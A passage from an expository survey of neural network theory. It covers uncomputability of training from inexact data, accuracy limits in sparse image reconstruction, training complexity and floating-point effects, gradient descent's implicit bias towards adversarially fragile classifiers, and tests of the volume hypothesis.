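Theorem 3.4 is about whether an algorithm can find a minimiser at all. It assumes that the algorithm never receives the exact training inputs, but can obtain approximations to any of them within 2⁻ᵏ, for any k, as many times as needed. The algorithm must eventually stop and give an answer that is right whichever valid approximations it received. Bastounis and colleagues justify this by pointing out that computers store even 1/3 only approximately, and that the rounding errors in a calculation often have the same effect as a small change to its input.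 In one way the model allows more than a real computer does, since no real computer can supply unlimited digits on request.

The algorithm only has to output the values that some near-minimiser gives on the training inputs, not the weights. A near-minimiser is a network whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest achievable. The theorem holds for a network of any dimensions, provided there are at least three times as many training points as the maximum number of pieces. For every randomised algorithm, there are training sets on which its answer is wrong by nearly 1/4 or more, with a probability as close to 1/2 as you like.

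The proof reuses the striped points. Point number k is

x^{k,δ} = (a/(k + 1 − κ), δ) if k is even, and (a/(k + 1 − κ), 0) if k is odd,

with any further coordinates equal to zero. The constant κ, between 1/4 and 3/4, keeps each point away from the edges of its stripe. The even points have the label 1.

If δ is above zero, the network that multiplies x₂ by 1/δ fits every point exactly, so every near-minimiser must give outputs close to the labels. If δ equals zero, no network of the chosen dimensions has enough pieces to match all the stripes, so every such network is off by at least 1/2 at some point. The correct answers for the two cases therefore differ by almost 1/2 somewhere, however small the positive δ is.

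When the algorithm runs on the data with δ = 0, every approximation of x₂ that it reads may be 0. It must stop at some stage, perhaps after reading the data to within 2⁻⁵⁰. If δ had been 2⁻⁶⁰, the same approximations would have been valid, so the algorithm would have given the same answer. But the correct values for the two data sets lie almost 1/2 apart, so one answer can't be within nearly 1/4 of both. Letting the algorithm make random choices doesn't help either. When δ is small enough, it behaves almost identically on both data sets, so its chances of success on the two add up to at most about 1. It therefore succeeds on one of them no more than about half the time.

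Bastounis and colleagues show that this failure persists even if the algorithm can call a subroutine that returns a near-minimiser for any approximate data supplied to it. The failure occurs because a near-minimiser for the approximate data may be far from one for the true data, not because the algorithm gets stuck in a poor local minimum.

The jump at δ = 0 depends on weights of unlimited size, since the fitting network needs a weight of 1/δ (or several smaller weights that multiply to it). If the weights have an upper limit, a small enough δ hardly affects the output and the jump disappears. For the squared error, a program could then get arbitrarily close to the lowest loss by searching a fine enough grid of weights, although the search might take impractically long. Every floating-point format imposes a limit on weight size, which is about 3.4 × 10³⁸ in fp32.

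The assumption of inexact data also doesn't fit an ordinary training run well, because the run computes its loss from the stored numbers. If the stored x₂ is 0, then δ is 0 for that run. The assumption fits better when the stored numbers approximate a physical quantity or a mathematical constant and the user needs the answer for the true value.

The theorem concerns a network's outputs. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) gives a related result about weights, showing that no algorithm can perfectly minimise the loss for a particular shallow network. However, a network whose weights are far from a minimiser's may still compute nearly the same function.

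### How many digits an algorithm can get right

In medical imaging, the true value matters. A magnetic resonance (MRI) scanner takes fewer measurements than the image has pixels, so software must reconstruct the image x from measurements y = Ax + e, where the matrix A describes the measuring process and e is noise. Many images fit the same measurements. Software often chooses the one that minimises a combination of the misfit to the measurements and the sum of the absolute values of the image's entries, which favours images with few nonzero entries.

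Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2021), in *Can Stable and Accurate Neural Networks Be Computed?*, asked whether an algorithm can train a network to output this minimiser. The entries of A are often values of sines and cosines, which a computer can't store exactly, so here too the algorithm works from approximations, which it can obtain to any accuracy. A suitable network always exists. But for every whole number K above 2, there is a class of problems for which no algorithm can guarantee an error of 10⁻ᴷ or less, and no randomised algorithm can achieve this with a probability above 1/2. For the same class, some algorithm can reach an error of 10⁻⁽ᴷ⁻¹⁾, though it may need an arbitrarily large amount of training data. An error of 10⁻⁽ᴷ⁻²⁾ is possible with a single training example. These limits hold even though all the problems are well-conditioned by the standard measures of numerical analysis.

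A problem with two unknowns shows how such a barrier arises. Find the numbers u and v with the smallest |u| + |v| that satisfy

u + (1 + t)v = 1.

If t is slightly positive, v is the more efficient way to reach 1, and the answer is close to (0, 1). If t is slightly negative, the answer is (1, 0). An algorithm that has read t as 0 to fifty digits still can't determine whether t is positive or negative. Its best compromise is (½, ½), which is about 0.71 away from both answers, so no algorithm can guarantee a smaller error. If the right-hand side is 0.001 instead of 1, the answers shrink a thousandfold, and the smallest error an algorithm can guarantee falls to about 0.0007. Scaling the problem this way can put that limit at any decimal place.

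The smallest value of |u| + |v| hardly changes as t passes through zero, and an algorithm can compute it to any accuracy, but the location of the minimiser jumps. Colbrook points out in *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks* that, in general, a loss close to the minimum does not imply a solution close to a minimiser. This is serious for image reconstruction, because the minimiser is the image. It matters less for an ordinary classifier, because the user wants correct labels, whichever minimiser provides them.

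Colbrook and colleagues also trained two kinds of network, LISTA and FIRENET, on problems from such classes, with 20 unknowns, 19 measurements and 8,000 training samples. LISTA is a trainable version of a standard iterative method, and FIRENET is their own design.

| Error sought | Error of LISTA | Error of FIRENET |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.260 |
| 0.001 | 0.0030 | 0.0026 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000030 | 0.0000015 |

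Each network misses the target but would meet one ten times looser. Improving the accuracy of the data from 2⁻¹⁰ to 2⁻³⁰ left the errors almost unchanged. This pattern is what the theorem predicts, although tests of two designs can't prove that no algorithm could meet the target.

Stable and accurate networks can be computed under some conditions. If two very different images produce almost the same measurements, a method that reconstructs both accurately must be unstable, because a tiny change in the measurements changes its output from one image to the other. A stable and accurate method is therefore possible only if the images of interest contain no such pairs. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* makes this precise with a condition on A called the robust null space property, which roughly ensures that sparse images with similar measurements are similar.

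When the condition holds, an explicit algorithm constructs a FIRENET with about n layers whose error is at most a constant times d + e⁻ⁿ, where d bounds the noise in the measurements plus the distance of the true image from a sparse one. Since e⁻ⁿ shrinks exponentially with depth, a moderate number of layers brings this bound close to a constant times d. For sampling patterns like those of MRI, a suitable random choice of measurements satisfies the condition with high probability. The algorithm builds the layers from the steps of an iterative optimisation method instead of training them by gradient descent.

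Stability alone is easy to get, since a network that always outputs zero is perfectly stable. In a less trivial example from Colbrook and colleagues, a network trained on pictures of ellipses was quite stable but almost entirely washed out a detail absent from its training pictures.

### Training with numbers of bounded length

If every weight has a limited number of bits, a given architecture has only finitely many networks. A program can try them all, so the claim that no algorithm exists no longer applies, and the remaining question is how long the search takes.

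Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Why ReLU?*, asked whether a given architecture has weights that reach a target loss on given data, when the total length of the weights in bits is at most a fixed polynomial in the size of the problem. They found that the answer depends on the nonlinear function in the neurons.

For ReLU and other functions made of straight pieces, the problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed set of weights, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds a set that works. For polynomials such as x², the problem is #P-hard for deep networks, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP problem. Researchers widely believe that this is harder than solving NP-complete problems, and that even checking a proposed solution is infeasible in the worst case.

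The difference comes from the number of digits. Squaring a number can double its length. After 30 layers of squaring, an 8-bit number can take up more than 8 billion bits. Multiplying by an 8-bit weight adds at most 8 bits, and ReLU adds none, so 30 such layers give a number of about 250 bits. Keeping the values small doesn't remove the difficulty with polynomials, because the digits then pile up after the point. Doron-Arad and Mossel show that even the sign of one entry of the gradient is probably infeasible to compute exactly. (This assumes a conjecture about polynomials, and that NP problems have no fast randomised algorithm.)

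Real software rounds after every operation instead of keeping billions of bits. Doron-Arad and Mossel confirm that a forward and backward pass is fast for any activation function rounded to a modest number of bits. But if fast, rounded arithmetic always gave the right sign for the gradient of a weight in a deep polynomial network, it would solve the problem that they show to be hard. So if their assumptions hold, it must give the wrong sign for some networks, and a step of gradient descent would then move the weight in the wrong direction.

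They also construct a learning problem that requires a constant number of examples in exact real arithmetic, but a number proportional to q when the computer rounds to q bits. Assuming exact arithmetic can therefore make learning look easier than it is on a real computer, and it can also make training look uncomputable.

Finding the best weights is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with no hidden neurons, according to a proof covered in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2023). The paper also gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the amount of data, for networks of fixed size in which each hidden neuron feeds at most one other neuron. Any ReLU architecture of fixed size can be converted into one of this kind that has the same depth and can express at least as much. The conversion adds neurons, which makes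 the best weights easier to find.

### Rounding as a source of extra power

Rounding also changes which functions a network can compute. In fp32, neighbouring numbers between 2²³ and 2²⁴ are exactly 1 apart, so adding 2²³ to a small positive number x and then subtracting 2²³ rounds x to the nearest whole number. Subtracting x from that whole number gives −0.25 for x = 0.25, +0.25 for x = 0.75, −0.25 for x = 1.25, and so on.

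A ReLU network with three hidden neurons can do this calculation. The neurons hold x + 2²³, 2²³ and x, and the output neuron takes the first value and subtracts the other two in order. In exact arithmetic, the output is 0 for every positive x, but in fp32 its sign changes about 2,000 times between x = 0 and x = 1,000. By the counting argument behind Theorems 2.2 and 3.4, a network with three hidden neurons can have at most four pieces. That argument fails for networks run on real machines, so neither theorem, as proved, covers them.

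Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, proved a general theorem about this kind of effect. For any function on inputs between −1 and 1, continuous or not, some floating-point network exactly matches the function's values, rounded to a floating-point format, at every input. This holds for most activation functions in use, and even for the identity function, which leaves its input unchanged. In exact arithmetic, a network with the identity function can compute only a linear function plus a constant, but floating-point rounding makes the network nonlinear.

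Hwang and colleagues also prove a result about interval analysis, which takes a range of possible values for each input and calculates a range that must contain the output. For a real network, the calculated range is usually wider than the true one, but they prove that some network makes it exactly as narrow as the range of the target function. So if any stable floating-point classifier exists, some network gives identical answers, and interval analysis can prove that this network is stable.

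This theorem is also about existence. Hwang and colleagues cite CIFAR-10 figures in which ordinary networks exceed 99% accuracy, while the best networks with a proof of stability stay below 63%. Their theorem shows that floating-point networks have enough expressive power, so the gap must have another cause, such as network size, training or the method of proof.

Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, applies the rules of calculus to each operation as if no rounding took place. For the three-neuron network, it gives a slope of 0 with respect to x everywhere. This is correct for the idealised network but useless for the computed one, whose output rises and falls a thousand times.

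Park, Park and Hwang (2026) show in *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* that for almost any table of outputs and almost any table of gradients with respect to the input, some floating-point network produces both, even if the gradients don't match how the outputs change. A network could classify every image correctly while backpropagation returned a gradient of zero for all of them. An attacker who relied on gradients would find no direction in which to alter an image, and might wrongly conclude that the network was stable.

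Some of these gradients are impossible in exact arithmetic. If a loss φ takes the network's output f(x) as its input, the chain rule gives

gradient of φ(f(x)) = φ′(f(x)) × gradient of f(x).

Halving φ′ should therefore halve the gradient, but floating-point multiplication can break this rule. Suppose that backpropagation multiplies φ′ by 2⁻¹⁴⁹, the smallest positive fp32 number, and later by factors whose product is 2¹⁴⁹. If φ′ is 1, the result is 1. If φ′ is 0.4, the first product rounds to 0, so the result is 0 instead of 0.4. Park and colleagues prove that a single network can make the gradient depend on φ′ in almost any way, as long as reversing the sign of φ′ reverses the sign of the gradient. That restriction remains because rounding is symmetric around zero.

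These are hand-built networks whose weights nobody expects training to produce, but they show that a theorem about all exact networks of some size does not automatically hold for floating-point networks of that size.

### Worst cases and ordinary data

One objection to all the impossibility results is that they concern specially built problems. Theorem 3.4 needs a tell-tale smaller than whatever accuracy the algorithm stops at, and the hardness proofs of Doron-Arad and Mossel encode difficult arithmetic in a network's layers. Doron-Arad and Mossel warn against reading their results as a claim that gradients are typically hard to compute, and their main #P-hardness proof relies on a non-standard loss function.

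*The Extended Smale's 9th Problem* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021), a companion paper on linear programming and the sparse methods used in imaging, proves the same pattern of K, K − 1 and K − 2 digits for these problems. It also reports that standard algorithms fail on basic problems drawn at random from ordinary probability distributions. For some classes of inputs, no algorithm can reliably decide whether a given solver has produced K correct digits, even with access to a perfect solver for the original problem.

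Yet people have used these methods successfully for decades, and the same paper explains why. For one standard sparse method, when the robust null space property holds, the accuracy at which fast computation becomes impossible lies between half the noise allowance and a constant times that allowance. Digits beyond that point would describe the noise and not the image, so losing them matters little. The computer-assisted proof of Kepler's conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, also relied on linear programs from a class that is uncomputable in general. The proof succeeded because it needed answers only for its own particular programs.

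This reply is weaker for neural networks. The random failures in the companion paper concern linear programming and sparse methods, not network training. Theorem 3.4 also requires far more training points than the network has pieces, while many practical networks have more weights than training examples. When a network has at least as many hidden neurons as examples, Cooper's construction fits every point whether δ is zero or not. The near-minimiser's outputs are then the labels, so the obstacle disappears.

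Theorem 2.2 does not explain the fragility of ordinary image classifiers either, because their dimensions are not the obstacle to stability. In Bunzel's comparison, adversarially trained networks are far harder to fool than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, and only somewhat less accurate. Ordinary training therefore produces fragile networks even though much more stable ones exist at roughly the same dimensions.

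## Clustered data, where gradient descent provably picks the fragile network

Theorists have proved that when data fall into well-separated clusters, gradient descent arrives at a fragile two-layer network even though a stable one exists. The proofs build on an older result about linear classifiers, which are simple enough that we can say exactly which solution gradient descent selects.

### The maximum-margin classifier

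A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. The inputs with a total of zero form a flat boundary between the two outputs. If one boundary separates the training data perfectly, usually infinitely many do. They differ in margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss, the loss in the one-weight example, converges to the boundary with the largest margin. This holds for every starting point and for any step size below a certain limit. Write z for an example multiplied by its label, so that the classifier is right when the score w·z is positive. After t steps the weights are

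w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a score of at least 1, and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets. The distance from an example to the boundary is its score divided by the length of w, so the shortest such vector has the largest margin. As log t grows, the first term takes over and w turns towards ŵ.

The reason lies in the gradient. Once an example has a high score, its loss is about exp(−score), and so is the strength of its pull on the weights:

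−∇L(w) ≈ Σ exp(−w·z) z

Each example pulls the weights towards itself. An example with a score of 10 pulls about 22,000 times harder than one with a score of 20. If the weights then double in length, the scores become 20 and 40, and the ratio rises to about 485 million. Soon only the examples nearest the boundary, the support vectors, still move the weights. If one support vector's score drops below the others, its pull grows exponentially stronger until the scores are equal again. The direction of w therefore settles into a combination of support vectors that all have the same score. Only the direction of ŵ has this property and also gives every other example a higher score.

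The weights turn toward ŵ very slowly. For the two examples z = (1, 0) and z = (0, 2), ŵ = (1, ½), and gradient flow from zero on the exponential loss gives w₁ = log(1 + t) and w₂ = ½ log(1 + 4t). The ratio w₂/w₁ converges to 0.5, but it is 0.600 at t = 1,000, 0.550 at t = 10⁶ and still 0.525 at t = 10¹², when the loss is already about 10⁻¹². Soudry and colleagues show that the error in direction generally shrinks like 1/log t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) investigates variable step sizes to speed this up.

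In *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, Bao (2026) proved that w turns part of the way towards ŵ much faster than the long-run rate suggests. For inputs of length at most 1 and a margin of 0.25, the result typically guarantees only that w comes within about 60 degrees of ŵ.

The slow improvement may explain why long training helps even when the training loss is tiny. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on held-out images. Between passes 50 and 4,000 through the training data, its test error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while its test loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. Growing weights make a network more confident in its remaining mistakes, which raises the loss even as the mistakes become fewer. The theorem doesn't cover this kind of network, but the results are consistent with it. The theorem also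 doesn't cover Adam, which ended at a different boundary on a small test problem.

For a linear classifier, this implicit bias improves stability. With the largest-margin boundary, an attacker has to move the nearest training point further to push it across than with any other linear boundary. In a neural network, the same preference for small-norm weights can reduce stability.

### Two networks for the same clusters

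Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, studied data in k clusters. The centre of each cluster is a vector of d numbers with length √d (the square root of the sum of their squares), and the centres are all at right angles to each other. Each example is a centre plus random noise of variance 1 in each of the d numbers. Some clusters are labelled +1 and the others −1. Training uses each example's label but not its cluster.

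Suppose that d = 10,000 and k = 25, with 13 positive clusters and 12 negative ones. Each centre then has length 100, and any two are about 141 apart. A network with only two hidden neurons can classify these data:

f(x) = ReLU((μ₁ + … + μ₁₃)·x) − ReLU((μ₁₄ + … + μ₂₅)·x)

where μ₁ to μ₁₃ are the positive centres and μ₁₄ to μ₂₅ the negative ones. Li and colleagues call this a feature-averaging network, because the sum of the centres points in the same direction as their average.

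At the positive centre μ₁, the first neuron gives 10,000 and the second gives 0. Suppose the input moves 4 units against each of the 13 positive centres' directions and 4 units along each of the 12 negative ones'. Each move changes one neuron's value by 400, so the first neuron drops to 10,000 − 13 × 400 = 4,800 and the second rises to 12 × 400 = 4,800. The output is then zero, and moving any further the same way flips the answer. Because the 25 directions are at right angles, the whole shift has a length of only 4 × √25 = 20, or √(d/k) in general.

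The random noise in each example has length about 100, five times that of this attack, but it does no harm because it is spread over all 10,000 dimensions. Its component in any one direction chosen beforehand is only about 1.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) gives a more stable network with one neuron per cluster. Neuron j computes ReLU(4μⱼ·x/d − 2), and the output adds the neurons for positive clusters and subtracts those for negative ones. A neuron outputs 2 at its own cluster's centre. At any other centre, the value inside its ReLU is −2, so it is off. The attack of length 20 changes each of these values by only 0.16, far too little to switch any neuron on, so the thresholds stop the 25 small changes from adding up. No shift of less than 50 from a centre can turn any neuron on or off, and the noise lowers this figure by only a few units.

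One network therefore fails at a shift of about 20 and the other at about 50. Theorists usually leave out the constants and compare √(d/k) with √d, which are 20 and 100 here. The general theorem of Frei and colleagues guarantees stability up to √d/8 in high enough dimensions. That formula would give 12.5 here, which is too low to show the difference, so the direct calculation is more informative at this size. No classifier can do much better than √d, because a shift of that order moves an example from one cluster to another.

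### Why training chooses the averages

The first proofs looked only at where training ends up. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, started from a theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky, which extends the maximum-margin result to ReLU networks. It considers the problem of finding the shortest list of weights that gives every training example a score of at least 1. If gradient flow gets all the training examples right, the direction of its weights converges to a solution of this problem's first-order conditions. (These are the equations that an optimum must satisfy, but a point that satisfies them might not be an optimum.)

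In a network, the length of the weights no longer measures how close the boundary is to the data. We can compare the two networks for the 25 clusters by scaling both to give each centre a score of 1 and splitting each neuron's size between its input and output weights so that the total squared length of the weights is as small as possible. That total is about 0.14 for the feature-averaging network. For 25 separate neurons it is at least 0.5 even without thresholds, and the thresholds that make the network stable raise it to about 50. A preference for short weights therefore strongly favours averaging.

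This comparison doesn't prove anything about training, since gradient flow may not find the shortest weights. Vardi and colleagues solved this problem for training examples that are nearly at right angles to each other by proving that every solution of the first-order conditions is fragile, whatever the network's width or starting weights. With m training examples, a single shift of order √(d/m), added or subtracted depending on the label, changes the answer on all of them. The theorem limits m to roughly d divided by the largest inner product between two examples, so it doesn't cover large data sets directly.

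Frei and colleagues extended the result to clusters, where the training set can be much larger than d, and to examples outside the training set. They proved that the trained network classifies nearly all new examples correctly, but that one shift of order √(d/k) flips nearly all of these answers. The shift depends only on the cluster centres, so it works against every two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow could reach on such data. Frei and colleagues also consider a classifier that gives each new input the label of the closest training example. When the noise is weak, it withstands shifts of order √d, so the data don't make fragility unavoidable.

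Neither proof shows which network training produces. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that gradient flow from small enough starting weights reaches the feature-averaging network, up to an overall scale. Li and colleagues then proved this in a slightly different setting, for gradient descent with finite steps. They fixed the output weights, half positive and half negative, and trained only the first layer.

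In their proof, Li and colleagues track the weights through training. A positive neuron, meaning one with a positive output weight, moves towards the positive examples that activate it and away from the negative ones. At the start its weights are random, and because the noise vectors are as long as the cluster centres, some examples from almost every cluster activate it. They show that after one step, every positive example activates every positive neuron. From then on, each example pulls equally on all the neurons of its class, so no neuron can specialise in one cluster.

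The pulls from different clusters also stay almost equal, through the same catching-up process as in the linear case. If the network's score on one cluster falls behind, the loss on that cluster's examples is higher and they pull harder. The weights of every positive neuron therefore approach

λ(t) · (μ₁ + … + μ₁₃)/d

and those of the negative neurons approach the same expression with the negative centres. The factor λ(t) grows like log(ηt), where η is the step size, just as the single weight grew in the one-weight example.

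The network settles into this pattern after about 1/η steps, so the result holds for finite training. At that point the network classifies nearly all new examples correctly, but a shift of order √(d/k) makes it misclassify nearly all of them. This proves, for these data, that training reaches a fragile rule, as Thesing and colleagues conjectured for deep learning in general.

### A different activation function, or different labels

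Small changes to the problem lead gradient descent to a much more stable network. Min and Vidal changed the activation function by raising the ReLU's output to a power p and rescaling it so that the result still grows in proportion to the neuron's weights. While the weights are small, training mostly changes the neurons' directions rather than their lengths. In this phase, each cluster that activates a neuron pulls on its direction in proportion to the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between the neuron and the cluster.

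For the ordinary ReLU, p = 1 and all these clusters pull equally, so the neuron turns towards their average. For p = 3, a cluster at a cosine of 0.6 pulls four times as hard as one at 0.3. The neuron turns towards the nearer centre, which then pulls harder. Min and Vidal conjectured that when p is 3 or somewhat larger, the neurons end up pointing at individual centres. In the example with 25 clusters, the resulting network would withstand shifts of up to about 71. This half of their conjecture is still unproved, because the proof by Li and colleagues covers only the ordinary ReLU, but it held in Min and Vidal's experiments with 10 clusters in 1,000 dimensions.

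Li and colleagues kept the ReLU but changed the labels. They trained the network to predict each example's cluster, with a separate group of neurons for each cluster's score. The standard multi-class loss raises score j only on examples from cluster j and lowers it on all others, so the neurons in group j turn towards μⱼ alone. To recover a binary prediction, Li and colleagues add the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtract those of the negative ones. They proved that this classifier withstands shifts of order √d.

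The finer labels don't guarantee stability. Li and colleagues also built a network that identifies nearly every cluster correctly, with a loss close to zero, but fails under a shift of order √(d/k). Its neuron for cluster j points towards μⱼ plus the sum of all the centres in its class. Gradient descent doesn't arrive at this network. Its implicit bias depends on the labels, and on exactly the same inputs it leads to the fragile solution with two labels and the stable one with 25.

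### Synthetic data, digits and photographs

Li and colleagues tested the theory on 1,000 artificial examples in 10 clusters, with d = 3,072 and five neurons for each class. After 100 steps with two labels, every neuron was almost equally aligned with all five centres in its class. With ten labels, each neuron was aligned with one centre. In the two-label case, neurons still averaged the centres when there were 50,000 examples, when the centres were slightly off right angles to each other, and when the centres had clearly unequal lengths.

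The step size and the starting weights mattered more. Li and colleagues tried step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.01 and several scales of starting weights, and concluded that averaging happens only when both are small. Larger values wouldn't necessarily produce a stable network, though. The theorem of Frei and colleagues holds for gradient flow from any starting weights, so a network can lose the pattern of averages and still be fragile.

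Adversarial training also helped on the artificial data. Li and colleagues trained a wider network against shifts of length 40, more than twice √(d/k) for these data. Its neurons partly separated the clusters, and it was only slightly less stable than the network trained on cluster labels. Two labels are therefore enough for gradient descent to find a fairly stable network, provided the loss penalises fragility.

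For real images, they trained ResNet-18, a standard deep network, to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones in MNIST and, separately, to tell the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. In both tasks, a network trained on all ten original labels withstood attacks better than one trained on only the two group labels. Min and Vidal found a similar benefit from their activation function on the even-or-odd task, although the neurons did not learn individual digits, as the theory suggests they would.

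These results are consistent with feature averaging but don't show that it caused the fragility. Ten labels carry more information than two, which might help for other reasons. Li and colleagues did find averaging directly in CIFAR-10, but they used a network already trained on CIFAR-10 and retrained only its last two layers. The earlier layers had probably sorted the pictures into clusters by then, which is the situation the theorem assumes.

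Finer labels also have an obvious problem as a general remedy, since ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers already train on all ten labels and are still very easy to fool. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may also average features within a class, such as the different parts of an object. They point to earlier work in which labelling the parts made image classifiers more robust. Their suggestion is a reasonable guess, but the proof doesn't cover it.

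### How far the proof reaches

The proof by Li and colleagues needs conditions that no practical data set meets. Up to a constant factor, d must be at least k¹⁰, which is about 10¹⁴ for 25 clusters. They say that their conditions may be stricter than necessary, and their experiments support this, since they used d = 3,072, far below the required 10¹⁰. The clusters are also tidy enough for a linear classifier to separate the two classes, unlike photographs, and deep networks have many more layers than the theorem allows.

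The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and a step size of at most about 1/d², which is 10⁻⁸ for the example with 25 clusters if every unstated constant is set to 1. At that step size, absorption in fp32 would freeze the weights when the scores reached about 1. Each neuron would already point close to the average by then, so rounding would leave the network less confident but probably just as fragile.

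The network gradient descent reaches depends heavily on the data and the loss. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one or two ReLU neurons, trained with the squared loss and finite steps. For random inputs with many more dimensions than examples, gradient descent ends close to the shortest weights that fit the data, but not exactly at them. With n examples and d independent features of equal variance, the gap is of order √(n/d), or about 0.01 for 100 examples and a million features. Exact agreement has been proved only for inputs exactly at right angles to each other. For the worst data sets, even a single ReLU neuron follows no such simple rule. Saying that "gradient descent finds the shortest weights" is therefore an approximation even in exact arithmetic.

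In another small network, gradient descent approaches the most stable solution, but extremely slowly. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) trained two ReLU neurons on two points, −1 with the label −1 and +1 with the label +1. The most stable boundary is at 0, midway between them. They proved that once the network classifies both points well enough, gradient descent moves the boundary towards 0, but its distance from 0 almost always shrinks only like 1/log t, where t is the number of steps.

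The boundary is at (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂), where each w is a neuron's weight and each b its constant term. The numerator converges to a value that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows like log t. If the numerator converges to 1 and the step size is 1, the boundary is about 0.07 from the best position after a million steps. Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate "prohibitively slow". That is a little harsh, because the network already has 93% of the best possible margin by then. But reaching 99% would take about 10⁴³ steps, and in fp32 the weights would stop growing after a few million steps.

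## Drawing weights at random instead of training them

In the proofs for clustered data, gradient descent is the reason training reaches one network rather than another. It might have much less influence on the choice of network in ordinary training. If most of the weight settings that fit the training data also do well on new data, almost any method that finds a perfect fit will find a good network.

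*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2022) proposed what researchers now call the volume hypothesis. Each setting of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and the settings that fit the training data form a region of that space. According to the hypothesis, networks that generalise, meaning that they also do well on examples outside the training set, fill most of the region. Networks that fit the training data but do poorly on other examples exist, but they take up so little of the region that a search rarely finds one.

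The hypothesis compares good and bad networks inside the fitting region, which can be extremely small. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied Pythia 31M, a small language model, in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They estimated that random starting weights would give nearly the same predictions as the trained model about once in 10^360,000,000 draws. Some algorithm therefore has to find the region, and the dispute is over whether the choice of algorithm matters.

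### Guess and check

A direct test of whether gradient descent's implicit bias explains why networks generalise is to draw every weight at random, check whether the network labels all the training examples correctly, and start again if it doesn't. Chiang and colleagues called this method guess and check. The first network to pass is a fair sample from the fitting region. If networks found this way are as accurate on new examples as trained ones, the implicit bias isn't needed to explain generalisation.

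Guess and check needs too many draws to be practical on large training sets. A rule that labelled n two-class examples by coin flips would get them all right with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is 1 in 65,536 for 16 examples and 1 in 4.3 billion for 32. With ten classes and 600 examples, random labelling would succeed with probability 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰. A random network's chances can be better or worse than this, but the number of draws still grows exponentially with the data. Chiang and colleagues therefore used only two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and between 2 and 32 training images. They found that guess and check was about as accurate on test images as stochastic gradient descent in this setting.

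Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, showed that the comparison had put gradient descent at a disadvantage. Chiang and colleagues started training from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which is large for these networks. Researchers usually draw smaller starting weights in layers with more inputs. Large weights produce large logits, so the loss is tiny by the time the network classifies every training image correctly. The gradient is then tiny too, so training nearly stops while the decision boundary is still close to some of the images.

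Peleg and Hein repeated the test with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, collecting 2,000 networks from each method. All were versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network. With the large starting weights, gradient descent averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With properly scaled starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number rescales the logits without changing which is largest.

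They also started gradient descent from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fitted every training image, but further training improved nearly all of them on the test images. As in the linear case, the weights kept moving towards larger margins after a perfect fit. So with 16 examples, the networks that generalise best are a small part of the fitting region, yet gradient descent reaches them. This is hard to reconcile with the volume hypothesis, at least for so little data.

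### Counting networks instead of drawing them

Physicists can measure very small regions without waiting for a random draw to land in them. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts simulation methods for molecules to estimate how much of the weight space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test accuracy. Entropy here is the logarithm of that volume. On MNIST, with 250 training images and a network of 362 weights, the volume at low training loss peaked at a test accuracy of about 76%, while stochastic gradient descent reached about 68%, so the typical network that fit the training data did better on the test than the trained one.

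Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training images, and suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They tested this with 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of small pictures of clothing. Both datasets have ten classes, and each training set had the same number of images from every class.

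Each weight can take only two values, +1 and −1, which makes the counting manageable. The base network has 75,958 weights, so there are 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible networks, and "volume" means the number of them that have a given property. A deeper version has an extra convolutional layer and 76,282 weights, and a wider one has 151,862.

They counted with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. It uses a grid in which each cell stands for one combination of training accuracy and test accuracy. The algorithm keeps an estimate g of how many networks belong in each cell, starting at 1 everywhere, and then wanders through the space of networks:

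1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, usually between 3 and 9, and calculate the new network's two accuracies.
2. Move to the new network if its cell has a g no larger than the current cell's. Otherwise, move with probability g(current)/g(new).
3. Multiply g for the cell the walk is now in by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718.
4. Once the walk has visited all the cells about equally often, replace f with its square root, clear the tally of visits and continue.

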